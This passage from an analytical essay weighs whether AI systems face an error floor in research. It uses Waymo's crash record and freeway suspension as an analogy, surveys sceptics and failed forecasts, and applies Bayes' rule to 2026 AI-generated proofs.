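Waymo's record in 2026 shows how far the march of nines has progressed. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about one injury crash per 1.5 million miles, compared with one per 260,000 miles for human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but this figure is less certain because it implies only about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance.

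Independent figures are also favourable to Waymo, but less so. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

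In November, the same cars lost access to freeways. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles declared them an "imminent hazard" there after they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped all freeway rides, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). A recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles in June had not fixed the problem (Slashdot, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*, 2026). The cars can still use city streets.

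The crash figures and the ban are compatible because a car can be much safer per mile than a human driver and still repeatedly mishandle one rare situation, much as gpt-oss-20b did with the fraction 2/7. This is a worrying precedent for research, where unfamiliar situations are normal.

Even so, the analogy is better evidence for slow progress than for a fixed limit. About twelve years after Karpathy's ride, the self-driving cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. The analogy also fits laboratory work better than formal proof, because a system can retry a failed proof but nobody can undo a failed experiment.

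In the Karpathy interview, Patel also objected that much of the decade went into teaching cars to perceive their surroundings and react sensibly to new situations, and that language models may already have those abilities. Karpathy was not convinced. He thought general software engineering was in some ways the harder problem, because it covers far more than one activity.

### What the sceptics hold

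In a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The question was not about error rates, and someone could agree with the majority and still expect AI to discover a great deal.

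Sutskever has given the most careful argument that models learn less well than people. People are reliable at mathematics and programming, although these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain for them. He infers that people have a better general method of learning, not just useful built-in knowledge. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt, because the teenager can sense how well the driving is going. In November 2025, he expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

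The argument is persuasive about learning efficiency but less so about the results a model can reach, since computers can make up for slow learning with enormous amounts of practice wherever a program can grade it. Sutskever also acknowledged that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which could make matching human learning harder than he hopes.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that language models stop learning once they are in use, because their weights no longer change. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he adds that the internet is finite and that the world is vastly more complex than any model or simulation of it. Models given more computing power therefore run short of human knowledge to learn from. Developers try to make up for the shortage with synthetic data, which programs or models generate. Javed, who co-founded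 Oak Lab with Sutton, replies that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good.

In formal mathematics, a proof checker can do much of that job, which may be one reason progress there has been so fast. Sutton's objection is more convincing for physical experiments. His example is the friction and wear in a robot's motors, which no simulation reproduces exactly. But any network with fixed weights would have the same problem, so this limit isn't specific to transformers.

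LeCun, best known in this debate for the formula on accumulating errors, thinks that text is too poor a source of knowledge and that AI has to learn how the world works from video and other sensory data. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in a March 2025 essay that models fill in gaps between known facts, while great scientists ask questions that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask.

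The proofs of 2026 count against part of Wolf's view. Claude's idea of chaining √X theta lifts astonished an expert in the field, even if it was gap-filling. But people had posed the famous problems, some of them long ago, and agents have shown poor judgement when planning open-ended research themselves. Wolf's doubt about whether AI can ask new questions therefore remains reasonable.

Sceptics often cite Karpathy too, but his view is milder. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, reports that Karpathy put AGI about a decade away and called the remaining problems "surmountable".

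Sutskever, Sutton and LeCun have a stake in the answer because they have all founded companies that pursue other methods. That may bias them, but they may also have founded the companies because they already held these views. Executives who sell today's models have the opposite incentive.

The opinions above that carry a date came before the results of autumn 2026. Among those who responded afterwards, Marcus questioned how much experts had guided the AI systems. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, concluded that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", as quoted by Mowshowitz. Even if he is right, AI might still face a limit in work that nobody can test.

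### Predicted limits that fell

Sceptics have a poor record when they name a specific limit. In 2022, LeCun said that no language model, however large, would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models answered such questions correctly.

People who expected rapid progress have also guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. Seven weeks later, Cotra raised the estimate to more than 100 hours. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, all of which should take a person more than eight hours.

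Cotra also argued that long projects may be less of a barrier than they look, because a year-long software project usually consists of many shorter tasks that different people can do. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the project while others worked on the parts. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a project well requires understanding the whole, but thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software.

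The most striking forecasting miss was the Riemann hypothesis. A week before Alpöge released the proof, the forecast on the site Metaculus was for about 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz warns that many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude did no better, giving the proof a 0.05% chance when asked about a 40-day window. After the proof was released, the chance of a solution to P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% on a betting market in about a week, which Mowshowitz considers an overreaction.

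These misses show that confident predictions of a barrier have been weak evidence that one exists. But LeCun's claim, Cotra's tasks and the Riemann hypothesis all concerned work that someone could check, so they are not evidence about research that can't be checked. Optimists have also been badly wrong, especially where reliability mattered. In 2019, for example, Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

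### How far the proofs should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows how much a success should lower belief in each reading of the hypothesis. It multiplies the earlier belief in each reading by the chance of the evidence if that reading were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table applies the rule twice, first to the computer-checked proofs of 2026 and then to the weak papers that agents wrote on hard-to-check questions. The starting beliefs and chances are invented for illustration, and the calculation treats the readings as mutually exclusive.

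| Reading | Belief at the start | Chance of the proofs | Belief after the proofs | Chance of the weak papers | Belief after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | 15% | 2% | 1% | 80% | 1% |
| Error floor | 25% | 30% | 24% | 80% | 34% |
| Cost | 30% | 30% | 28% | 60% | 31% |
| No important limit | 30% | 50% | 47% | 40% | 34% |

The proofs almost rule out the view that transformers cannot do the reasoning, because they would be very surprising if that were true. They barely change how plausible an error floor is, because the proof checker removed the errors. The weak papers make an error floor more plausible than it was before considering either the proofs or the papers.

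That last step depends heavily on how likely the weak papers would be if there were no important limit. Someone who thinks that models are merely behind on hard-to-check work might put that chance at 70%. Their belief in an error floor would then end at 27%, barely above where it began.

The theorems are also not independent evidence, because the proofs came from similar models using the same kind of checker. Once the first proof had shown that this combination works, the next four were much less surprising. Five independent proofs, each with the chances in the table, would cut belief in an error floor from 25% to 6%, so these five should cut it by less.

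### When a possible limit stops being testable

A person who thinks there might be an unknown limit can always keep thinking so. If the suspected limit makes no outcome more or less likely, Bayes' rule leaves belief in it unchanged whatever happens. If the limit is supposed to be a failure rate, then after n tasks without a failure, a rate a little below 3/n is still plausible under the rule of three. Eventually the supposed rate is too low to matter. If experts checked 30,000 results and found no errors, an error rate of 1 in 20,000 would still be possible, but it would hardly stop anyone from using the results.

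Sutskever's forecast is only partly testable. He expects current methods to peter out, but also to keep improving and earn enormous revenue, so steady progress would not contradict him. He would be wrong if current methods produced a system that learned as well as a person does.

A testable claim includes a kind of task, an error rate and a date. For example, one could predict that until 2030 at least 5% of AI-written papers on unpublished research questions will reach a false main conclusion, however much computing power developers use. If none of 60 randomly chosen papers had a false main conclusion, one could reject that prediction at 95% confidence by the rule of three. At a week per paper, one expert could check all 60 in a little over a year.
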